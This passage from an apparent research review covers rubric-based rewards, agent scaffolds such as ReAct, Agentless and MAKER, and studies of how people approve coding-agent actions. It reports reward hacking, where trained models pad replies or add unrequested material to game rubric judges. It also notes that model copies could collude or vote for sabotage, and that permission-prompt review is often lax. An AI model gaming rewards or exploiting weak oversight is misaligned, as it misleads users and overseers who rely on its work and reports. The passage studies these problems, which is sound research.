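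The first three benchmarks favour checklists, since they also count whether a reply meets separate requirements. Skywork, a ready-made reward model that gives each reply a single score, did better than the checklist on the two general benchmarks, with 55.1 and 44.8. A general criterion can therefore work well if the scorer has had suitable training. The checklist version also used programs, so it differed from the judge's overall score in more than the list.

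In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used criteria that require expertise. They collected about 20,000 questions in medicine and as many in science, each with a reference answer. A language model turned each answer into a rubric, a weighted list averaging about 7.5 criteria. One question concerns a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The standard formula gives a dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but the rubric requires the reply to recommend about 150 over the first four hours, because rapid correction is risky. A judge who doesn't know that rapid correction is risky can still check whether the reply recommends about 150 units.

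The generic baselines were a score from 1 to 10 and a fixed checklist for whether a reply was correct, complete, concise and useful. In the best rubric method, the judge saw all the specific items and gave one score. This method beat the 1-to-10 score by up to 31 per cent, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded on physicians' criteria, and by up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The fixed checklist also did worse than the specific rubrics.

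A further experiment on HealthBench separates the value of the list from the value of the expert knowledge in it:

| What the judge received during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The reply alone | 23.9% |
| The reply and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |

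Showing the judge a reference answer closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the plain score and the best rubric. Much of the plain score's weakness therefore came from information the judge lacked. But a list of criteria also helped when its writer had no reference answer. Even criteria from a 7-billion-parameter model led to a score of 31.9 per cent. Perhaps it helps to decide what a good reply needs before reading one.

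*ARES* (2026) compares an overall score, a fixed list of general criteria and question-specific rubrics on the same training questions. The specific rubrics did best on average, but the fixed list did better on HealthBench and on WritingBench, a writing benchmark. The HealthBench result conflicts with that of Gunjal and colleagues, so the advantage of specific criteria probably depends on how they are written and which questions the model trains on.

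### A checklist for an agent's next step

Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025) apply task-specific criteria to next actions with Web-Shepherd, a process reward model for agents that use websites. The model turns the user's request into a checklist, typically of three to five subgoals. The subgoals are broad, such as "filter the results" instead of "click filter A", so that an agent can reach them by different routes.

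For each proposed action, the model estimates the probability that each subgoal is complete and the probability that it is in progress. The subgoal's score is the first probability plus half the second, and the action's score is the average across subgoals. Suppose an agent has to search for a laptop bag, filter by colour, sort by price and open the cheapest result. After an action, the search is certainly complete, the filter has a 0.6 chance of being complete and a 0.4 chance of being in progress, and the agent hasn't begun the other two. The subgoals score 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, so the action scores 0.45.

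Kim and colleagues tested judges on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 web tasks. At each step, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions and carried out the one its judge scored highest.

| Judge | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini without a checklist | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 24.2% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.6% |

The two GPT-4o-mini rows are the closest comparison here between a general and a task-specific judgment of next actions. The agent completed 26 tasks without the checklist and 40 with it. It completed 39 with no judge at all, so the checklist mostly stopped a poor judge from doing harm. When the stronger GPT-4o was the agent, the GPT-4o-mini judge lowered its success rate from 31.5 to 26.7 per cent even with a checklist.

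Web-Shepherd improved both agents, but it had also trained on about 40,000 labelled comparisons between actions. In a separate test, versions trained without checklists were much less accurate, which suggests the checklists and the training both mattered.

Checklists did not help every judge. In another test, each judge ranked an expert's action against four alternatives. The judge's score was the average of 1 divided by the rank it gave the expert's action, expressed as a percentage. On WebArena tasks with text input, a checklist raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 34.4 to 60.0 and GPT-4o's from 59.2 to 69.7, but lowered Qwen2.5-VL-72B's from 54.6 to 52.3.

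Web-Shepherd's checklists sometimes included impossible subgoals, such as using a filter on a site that had none. An agent can't complete such an item, so including it makes the score wrong. The checklist made progress easier to describe, but Web-Shepherd still had to predict which actions would lead to progress, and it underrated some whose value appeared later, such as scrolling down to the information the agent needed.

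### What judges can check and what lists leave out

Narrow questions can help a weak overseer. When Gunjal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter judge, rubrics raised the trained model's score from 22.0 to 26.7 per cent. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the score rose only from 24.9 to 25.0 per cent, so the benefit did not depend simply on the judge's size.

A short item can still be hard to judge if it contains two requirements. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge accepted an item that three stronger judges all rejected (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In about a third of them, the item required two things and the reply met only one. "Does the email apologise and allow 30 days?" should therefore be split into two items.

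Mahmoud and colleagues also tested what happens when a rubric leaves something out. They trained a model on medical rubrics with a fairly accurate judge, then had three stronger models compare its replies with those from before training. With the rubric, the three models preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's replies gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

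About 90 per cent of the rubric weight rewarded replies for including something, while only 8.6 per cent went to items that checked whether claims were true or that ruled something out. Listing facts that a reply should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead someone. Gunjal and colleagues tried adding warnings about common mistakes to their rubrics, but the trained model's score was 37.2 per cent with or without them. They suspect the warnings didn't help because it is hard to predict which mistakes a model will make.

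The checklist method has the same weakness on safety. On a test of whether a scorer prefers the better of two replies, it got 71.4 per cent of the safety questions right, compared with 93.0 per cent for Skywork. A checklist drawn from a user's request will probably leave out dangers that the user didn't mention.

### How models game a list

A model in training can exploit the way item scores are added up, as well as the judge. In the email example, a reply that meets every item except the amount owed scores 0.7, even though it would cause a new billing error. A reply that gives the correct total and amount owed but is too long and has no apology or deadline scores only 0.6.

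Real training can have the same result. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 paper on rubric rewards, describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on weighted sums of medical rubric scores. Its score on the detailed criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether a reply states an urgent referral clearly, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

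The incentive to add unrequested material was measurable before training. Adding the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised a reply's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed the score. Unlike the debaters in Collman's question-ignoring argument, the model added unrequested material because the scoring rule rewarded it, whether or not a judge would have preferred the result.

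*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports what happened when the wording of the items stayed the same and only the method of combining them changed:

| How the judge used the medical criteria | Score on physicians' criteria |
|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 |
| Scored each item and added the results | 26.0 |
| Required all items in a group to hold | 34.9 |
| Read the whole list and gave one score | 36.7 |

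A single judgment informed by the whole list recovered nearly 40 per cent of the loss, while limiting replies to half the length recovered almost none of it. This supports using specific items to inform a general judgment instead of adding up separate verdicts. But every trained version in the table still did worse than the original model on these criteria, and an AI, not physicians, applied them. With summed items, scores for appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

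A weak judge makes gaming easier. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the share of newly accepted items that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent as the model trained against GPT-4o-mini. Against a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. *MetaRubric* (2026) finds that a judge may still accept an item after someone deletes the passage that satisfied it. Other items take little thought to satisfy. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a standard disclaimer that earns credit for advising the user to see a doctor.

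*Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits criteria during training to make them harder to game. In the checklist experiment, early versions of the model sometimes wrote an overview of a reply instead of the reply itself. The researchers used a simpler remedy, adding one general item to every list to check whether the reply addressed the request directly, without unnecessary material, and in a suitable tone.

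General criteria can be gamed. The chatbot in Kundu and colleagues learned to avoid harm by evading questions, and the "best for humanity" principle did not prevent this. The studies of rubric gaming also provide little evidence on whether a plain overall score would have been harder to game under the same training.

### Using the criteria in new domains

Training on specific criteria can carry over to questions with different criteria. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports that its rubrics for general chat improved all three tested models' answers on a difficult set of health conversations. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a model trained on criteria from scientific documents improved most on GPQA, which also tests science, and less on two sets of mathematics problems. Web-Shepherd's larger version ranked actions on WebArena, which was outside its training distribution, at least as well as on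 tasks closer to its training data.

Transfer can also fail within a field. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MedQA, a medical exam, fell from 65.2 to 62.6 per cent after training on summed medical rubrics. The score of an 8-billion-parameter version barely changed, from 69.0 to 68.9 per cent.

A person or a model also has to write a new list of criteria for each new domain. A general criterion needs no rewriting, although the judge still has to interpret it. Some recent designs reuse part of the list. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes a project that merged HealthBench's separate criteria into 29 shared ones and used them as a training reward. *Open Rubric System* (2026) starts with general principles and adds reusable criteria for fields such as programming and creative writing.

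*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026) applies this approach to agents that operate software through its screens. Its judge uses a standard rubric for the type of task, plus at most two items for the particular request. Each extra item must come from an explicit phrase, value or limit in the user's instruction, and the system can add none if it finds no reliable one. This should reduce invented requirements like Web-Shepherd's missing filter, but the extra items can't cover a danger the instruction doesn't mention.

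## Comparisons of agent scaffolds

A scaffold sets the question that an agent answers, much as a rubric changes the question for a judge. Its builder can repeatedly ask for the next action or ask a fixed series of specific questions. Software repair allows the most direct comparison because the same tests can score both designs.

### The standard loop

The usual agent loop follows a pattern that Yao, Zhao and colleagues set out in *ReAct* (2022). At step *t*, the model receives the context

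*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *o*ₜ),

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* is an action. The model's next action and its result then join the context, as in the invoice repair.

ReAct (reasoning and acting) also lets the model write thoughts, which stay in the context but change nothing in the outside world. After the failed invoice test, for example, an agent might write that the total is missing the last price, so the loop may stop too early.

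Yao and colleagues tried this on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one article, and FEVER, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim. They used PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and gave it a few worked examples and three possible actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
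|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning without actions | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| Thoughts and actions | 27.4% | 60.9% |

Looking things up helped the model check claims but not answer HotpotQA questions. The best scores, 35.1 per cent on HotpotQA and 64.6 per cent on claim checking, came from combining the lookup loop with a majority vote over answers the model reasoned out without tools.

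In a hand check of HotpotQA answers, invented facts or reasoning caused 56 per cent of the failures without tools and none in the loop. But faulty reasoning caused only 16 per cent of the failures without tools, compared with 47 per cent in the loop. There, the model often repeated its earlier thoughts and actions because it couldn't work out what to do next.

The loop did better on longer tasks. With one or two worked examples, it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and by 10 points in WebShop, a simulated online shop. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that alternating thoughts with actions explains such gains. It found that they came from the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test problems, and that even replacing words in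 the examples with synonyms could affect the results.

Developers have since trained models specifically to work in loops, so the 2022 scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The basic design is still in use, though. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the evaluation organisation METR updated through May 2026, lists ReAct among the scaffolds METR uses to test new models, alongside the coding products Claude Code and Codex.

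### A fixed sequence of questions

Agentless does without the loop by asking where the fault is, what patch would repair it and what test would reproduce it. Xia and colleagues ran it on the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite and compared it with published results for agents that choose their own actions. These are some of the open-source systems:

| System | Model | Issues solved | Average cost per issue |
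|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 30.7% | not reported |
| OpenDevin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 | 18.0% | $2.51 |

Agentless solved more issues than any open-source agent and cost less than half as much as SWE-agent. But it was not the cheapest system, and several commercial agents solved more issues, the best of them 43.0 per cent. One commercial agent, MentatBot, solved 38.0 per cent with the same model that Agentless used. Most of the companies behind the commercial agents released only the agents' patches, so Xia and colleagues could not check how the agents had produced them.

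The systems differed in more than their questions. Agentless wrote 40 patches for each issue, used tests to remove the weaker ones and chose the most common of the rest. Someone could also run an agent loop 40 times and choose among the results.

Set questions let a designer grade each answer separately. When Xia and colleagues asked GPT-4o for suspicious files, its list included the ones that needed editing for 78.7 per cent of issues. The final patches covered the right files for 69.7 per cent of issues, the right functions for 52.0 per cent and the right lines for 35.3 per cent. To grade the same step in a loop, someone would first have to work out which turns decided where the fault was.

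The answers to the question about tests were the worst. Agentless produced a test that seemed to reproduce the problem for 213 of the 300 issues, but only 94 of those tests passed when run on the developers' own fix. Xia and colleagues attributed this partly to issue descriptions with too little information. They also found that 5 per cent of the descriptions suggested a misleading solution, which could misdirect either design.

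### From set questions to the open loop

Designers may not have to choose one design for everything if practice on specific questions builds skills that an agent can use in a loop. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Kimi-Dev* with a 72-billion-parameter model trained for two roles. The bug fixer finds the faulty file and edits it. The test writer finds the right test file and adds a test that should fail before the repair and pass after it.

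A program could check the answers in both roles. During reinforcement learning, a patch earned a reward if it passed the correct tests, and a test earned one if it failed on the original code and passed with the correct patch applied. Intermediate steps earned no reward.

Yang and colleagues tested the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that human programmers can solve. With preset questions, it solved 60.4 per cent, the best result for a fixed workflow. They then trained it on 5,016 recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet working in a loop. The resulting model solved 48.6 per cent when it also worked in a loop.

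That comparison favours the fixed workflow, which got its higher score by writing 40 patches and 40 tests for each issue and submitting the patch that did best on the tests. With one patch and one test, it solved 48.0 per cent of issues, almost the same as one run of the loop. Extra attempts also helped the loop more. At least one of ten loop runs succeeded on 74.0 per cent of issues, while the fixed workflow needed 30 attempts to reach 73.8 per cent.

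To measure how much the earlier training had helped, Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-72B, the base model they had started from, on the same recordings. The base model reached its best single-run score after training on all 5,016 recordings. The model with all the earlier training matched that score after about 100.

Most of the fully trained model's advantage over the base model came from better first repairs. Each model attempted every issue three times, for a total of 1,500 runs. The first complete repair was correct in 605 runs for the fully trained model and 484 for the base model. Later testing and revision added 113 successes for the fully trained model and 94 for the base model. So 121 of the fully trained model's 140 extra successes came before the agent had responded to any test of its repair. The fully trained model also kept solving more issues beyond 70 turns, while the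 base model's progress slowed at around 50.

This is good evidence that skills carry over, but set questions may not be the only cause. Before reinforcement learning, the model had trained on about 150 billion tokens. Roughly half were synthetic examples of reasoning and agent interaction, which the developers repeated several times. A version that stopped before reinforcement learning caught up with the fully trained one once both had learned from 200 loop recordings.

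Practice on specific questions also had a drawback. When Yang and colleagues ran the models in an agent loop without first training them on recordings of the loop, the version trained with reinforcement learning did worse than the version just before it. They suspect it had become too used to the format of the set questions. A small amount of practice in the loop removed this disadvantage.

### Loops and fixed workflows since 2025

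By late 2025, the best loops solved more issues on SWE-bench Verified than the best fixed workflow. Yang and colleagues list single-attempt scores of 74.9 per cent for GPT-5 in OpenAI's own scaffold and 72.7 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. Kimi-Dev, the fixed workflow, scored 60.4 per cent even with 40 attempts.

These systems use different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the scaffold. In a closer comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50.8 per cent of issues with a fixed workflow that generated 40 patches, and 49.0 per cent in a single run of SWE-agent. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 72.7 per cent with the same kind of loop as SWE-agent. Much of the weakness that Agentless was designed to avoid therefore seems to have come from the models of 2024, which were easily confused over many turns.

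In 2026, loops are the normal way to test frontier models on software tasks. METR pairs each model with a scaffold that provides tools and "manages the interaction loop". It tests scaffolds on a small set of tasks before choosing one for the main test. This shows what evaluators expect to work best, but it is not a controlled comparison with fixed workflows. A controlled comparison would run one current model in both designs with the same tools and number of attempts.

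The designs have also become harder to distinguish. The SWE-agent prompt that Yang and colleagues describe recommends five stages: explore the project, reproduce the error, edit the code, run the test again and check unusual cases. The agent still chooses its next action, and can repeat a stage, return to an earlier one or stop, but it has a list of specific jobs to consider. An invoice agent that followed the list would be more likely to find the other program that relied on the bug.

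### Errors that lead to more errors

A loop shows the model everything it has done, including its mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this matters by separating planning (deciding which steps to take) from execution (carrying them out).

Models received a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "river" is 12, "stone" is −5 and "cloud" is 30, the correct totals are 12, 7 and 37. The words served as the plan and the dictionary contained all the necessary knowledge, so any mistake was a failure of execution.

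Almost every model got the first step right nearly every time, but even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Small errors add up over many steps even if the error rate is constant, but here the error rate also rose. Sinha and colleagues measured this by checking each addition against the model's own previous total, so a model that wrongly wrote 8 after "stone" and then wrote 38 after "cloud" was counted as making only one mistake.

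The longer input, the errors in it, or both could explain the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfect, but smaller models were still less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy.

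Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more mistakes. Telling the models to check their own answers did not completely solve the problem, but removing old turns from the input reduced it.

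By contrast, Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The scaffold also removed their thinking from earlier turns, which may have helped them treat each turn as a new problem. Sinha and colleagues inspected the models' thinking and found no references to the earlier answers.

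Thinking also let models carry out more steps in a single answer. Without it, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, the longest sums that models got right at least 80 per cent of the time were as follows:

| Model | Steps in one answer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

These results weaken one objection to repeating the next-action question: that a long history must make an agent unreliable. But the task was much simpler than real work. Each turn had one correct answer, and a model could calculate it without examining how the total had gone wrong. A repair agent must read its history to know which edits it has tried. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent tests, including ALFWorld and WebShop.

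### A million moves, one at a time

An agent can answer the next-action question without seeing its full history if the current situation contains everything it needs. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used this approach to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Models that tried to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks but failed completely with larger stacks.

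Their system, MAKER, makes a separate request for every move:

1. The model receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. It replies with one move and the position that results.
3. MAKER repeats the request until one reply has *k* more votes than any other.
4. The winning position becomes the input for the next move.

With *k* = 3, three identical replies settle a move. If one of the first three replies differs, an answer must lead by three votes, such as 4–1, to be chosen.

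Suppose there are only two candidate answers, the votes are independent, and each vote is right with probability *p*. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If every vote in it switched sides, the wrong answer would win instead. The original sequence contains *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is more probable than the switched one by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))^*k*. The same factor applies to every such pair of sequences. The right answer therefore wins with probability

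1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

For the whole puzzle, MAKER has to win all 1,048,575 votes, so its chance of success is this probability raised to the power of 1,048,575. Small changes in *k* have a very large effect:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance of a perfect run if *p* = 0.99 | Chance of a perfect run if *p* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | over 99.99% |

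At *p* = 0.99, each increase of one in *k* makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. This takes few extra votes, because most moves need only the minimum number. With *k* = 4, the average is about 4.1 votes per move, or 4.3 million for the puzzle.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without extended reasoning, and set *k* to 3. MAKER completed the puzzle without error. Stronger reasoning models would have cost thousands of dollars more and were not much more accurate on single moves.

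Voting works best when each vote covers only one move. If a reply contains *m* moves, it counts as a correct vote only if all *m* are correct. By the paper's cost formula, at *p* = 0.99 and with the same *k*, voting on blocks of 100 moves would cost about 2.7 times as much as voting on single moves, and voting on blocks of 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much. This may help explain why Sinha and colleagues saw only marginal gains from majority voting when models carried out many steps in one answer.

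### Errors that voters share

The formula assumes independent votes, but copies of one model can make the same mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues compared the first two votes on every move. If errors had been independent, both votes would have been wrong on no more than one or two moves in the whole puzzle. When they accepted very long replies and repaired badly formatted ones, both votes were wrong much more often than that.

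MAKER reduced errors by discarding suspicious replies instead of repairing them. It rejected any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The error rate rose from around one in 1,000 to about one in ten once replies passed about 700 tokens, apparently because the model's reasoning had become confused and repetitive. Even with these precautions, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

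Rejecting a reply that contains only one move wastes little work, far less than discarding a forty-turn repair because of one badly formatted command. Small steps therefore make strict checking practical for both generic and task-specific questions.

### Why the steps need a right answer

MAKER relies on the correct move being the most common reply and never looks it up while running. If *p*, the chance that a single reply is correct, falls below one half, voting makes errors more likely. At *p* = 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes gives the correct move a 23 per cent chance of winning, and requiring a lead of four reduces that to 16 per cent.

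Meyerson and colleagues could estimate *p* in advance because their strategy determined the right move in every position. They tested models on a random sample of moves, calculated the error rates and chose *k* accordingly. Without known answers, a designer would have to estimate *p* another way, and agreement among the voters is a poor substitute if they make the same mistake.

Many next-action questions also have no single right answer. An invoice agent could sensibly run the test again, open the program or look at where the price lists come from. If the votes split among these, none may get far enough ahead to be chosen, although any would do. A program that looks for exact matches will also count slightly different wordings of the same edit as different answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to recognise equivalent answers, but that adds another judgment that may be wrong.

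Each request also included the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model never had to decide how to approach it. An agent free to choose its next action could have written a short program that solved the puzzle without a million requests. Meyerson and colleagues ruled out tools because they wanted to test execution alone.

They leave planning to future work and expect it to involve uncertainty that repeated voting may not remove. In a preliminary version, some agents proposed ways to split a problem, others voted on the proposals, and others solved and combined the parts. This gave promising results on multiplying large numbers, where a program can still check the answer.

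### The length of tasks agents can complete

Frontier agents now do long tasks without such a detailed plan. METR measures their progress by the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that an agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to do it, then fits a curve relating task length to the agent's chance of success. A ten-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent takes. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

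In METR's first paper on time horizons, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) put the horizon of leading models at about 50 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress was fast and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the November update added tasks that take people far longer and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

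The exact time horizons are less certain than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

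Progress also depends on whether the result is easy to check. Newsroom America reports that models did less well on the tests in METR's November set that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Everyday work inside companies may be harder still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. METR warns that its tasks are tidier than most paid work and require less background knowledge.

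METR's definition of a long task excludes work that someone could easily split into independent pieces, such as a thousand separate mathematics problems, so a million Hanoi moves would not count. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what the agent has already tried. For such work, an agent needs at least a good summary of its history, and a designer can't write all the specific questions in advance.

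### What the scores leave out

All these tests measure capability, by recording whether a patch passed its tests, a puzzle solution had no errors or a task met its success criteria. Oversight depends on whether a person or program would notice a harmful or mistaken step and could stop it in time, so an agent can score highly even when oversight is very poor. An agent can also pass an automatic check without doing the task as intended, so METR uses language models, keywords and human reviewers to search its test runs for reward hacks.

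The scores still matter to an overseer. Few people will use a design that rarely completes the work, however easy it is to supervise. An agent that makes fewer mistakes also leaves less for the overseer to catch. But a more capable agent can take on longer jobs, which leave longer records to examine.

Builders disagree about which records are easier to follow. Xia and colleagues criticise loops because a wrong decision can be hard to find among dozens of turns. Yang and colleagues see a similar problem in fixed workflows, where a mistake may be somewhere in the long reasoning behind a single answer. Yao and colleagues argue that written thoughts let people inspect an agent's reasons and correct its behaviour by editing those thoughts. That is less reassuring if the content of the thoughts contributes little to the agent's success, as *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic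 Large Language Models* found.

Task scores can't settle this disagreement. A better test would be to hide the same faulty edit in both kinds of record and measure how often reviewers find it and how long they take.

Meyerson and colleagues make a broader safety argument for very small steps. If each request has one narrow purpose, designers can limit what the model sees and can affect. Separate agents would have less opportunity to collude, and small models could do most of the work. The Hanoi experiment supports the claim about small models, but it included no agent that was trying to cause harm. Even without communicating, copies of one model might all vote for the same sabotage.

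Narrow steps can also hide a fault in the plan. If the test for the invoice program is wrong, a system could vote correctly on every small edit needed to pass it and still produce a program that bills customers the wrong amount. Someone who sees only one edit at a time is unlikely to notice the fault.

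## Observations of people approving agent actions

Many coding agents ask permission before they act, so people who use them often see the work one command or edit at a time. A developer may answer dozens of these requests in a day. Each request is a next-action question, and usage records show how people answer.

### How a permission prompt works

When an agent chooses an action, the scaffold can hold it back and show it to the user, who allows or refuses it before the agent continues. The product's builders decide which actions need permission. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. They need permission to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because such a change could alter their own permissions. Some coding tools also let users approve a type of action for a session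 or longer, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions.

"May I do this?" is a narrower question than "What should be done next?", since an action can be acceptable and still be a poor choice. The approval prompt also appears only when the agent proposes an action, so it can't draw attention to a step the agent leaves out, such as running the other tests.

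### What people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 per cent. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python command, for example, lets the agent do almost anything by writing a Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

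An approval rate can't show whether the approvals were right. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. A reviewer who rejects those 10 and 20 harmless ones approves 97 per cent, and so does a reviewer who approves all 10 and rejects 30 harmless ones. Anthropic infers from the high rate that many users click without reading, which is plausible but needs other evidence to establish.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, they had approved a prompt that didn't make clear what the command would do to their files. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. These reports can't show how often review works, because people rarely report cases where it prevented harm.

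Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing the information because of time pressure, fatigue or the volume of material. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or a deadline rather than growing trust in the agent.

Developers who review code carefully can be less careful about approving actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions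 this way, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not. These figures are self-reported, and it can be sensible to approve a familiar, low-risk action without close review.

The survey also suggests that permission prompts miss much of what developers worry about. Developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had requested (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent stepped in because of a risky or destructive command, the problem a permission prompt is best suited to catch.

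### From approving actions to interrupting them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions to describe how people's habits change with experience. The company could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but it could see only individual tool uses by agents that other companies had built on its models. It sampled about a million of these tool uses. Claude classified features such as task difficulty because privacy limits kept the researchers from reading the records.

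People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 per cent of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9 per cent among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary.

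That interpretation is reasonable, but there are others. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. And people who are comfortable with agents are probably more likely to reach 750 sessions.

Like the approval rate, the interruption rate measures users' behaviour, so it can't show how many harmful actions they missed or whether they stepped in soon enough. Users most often interrupted to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32 per cent of interruptions). In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

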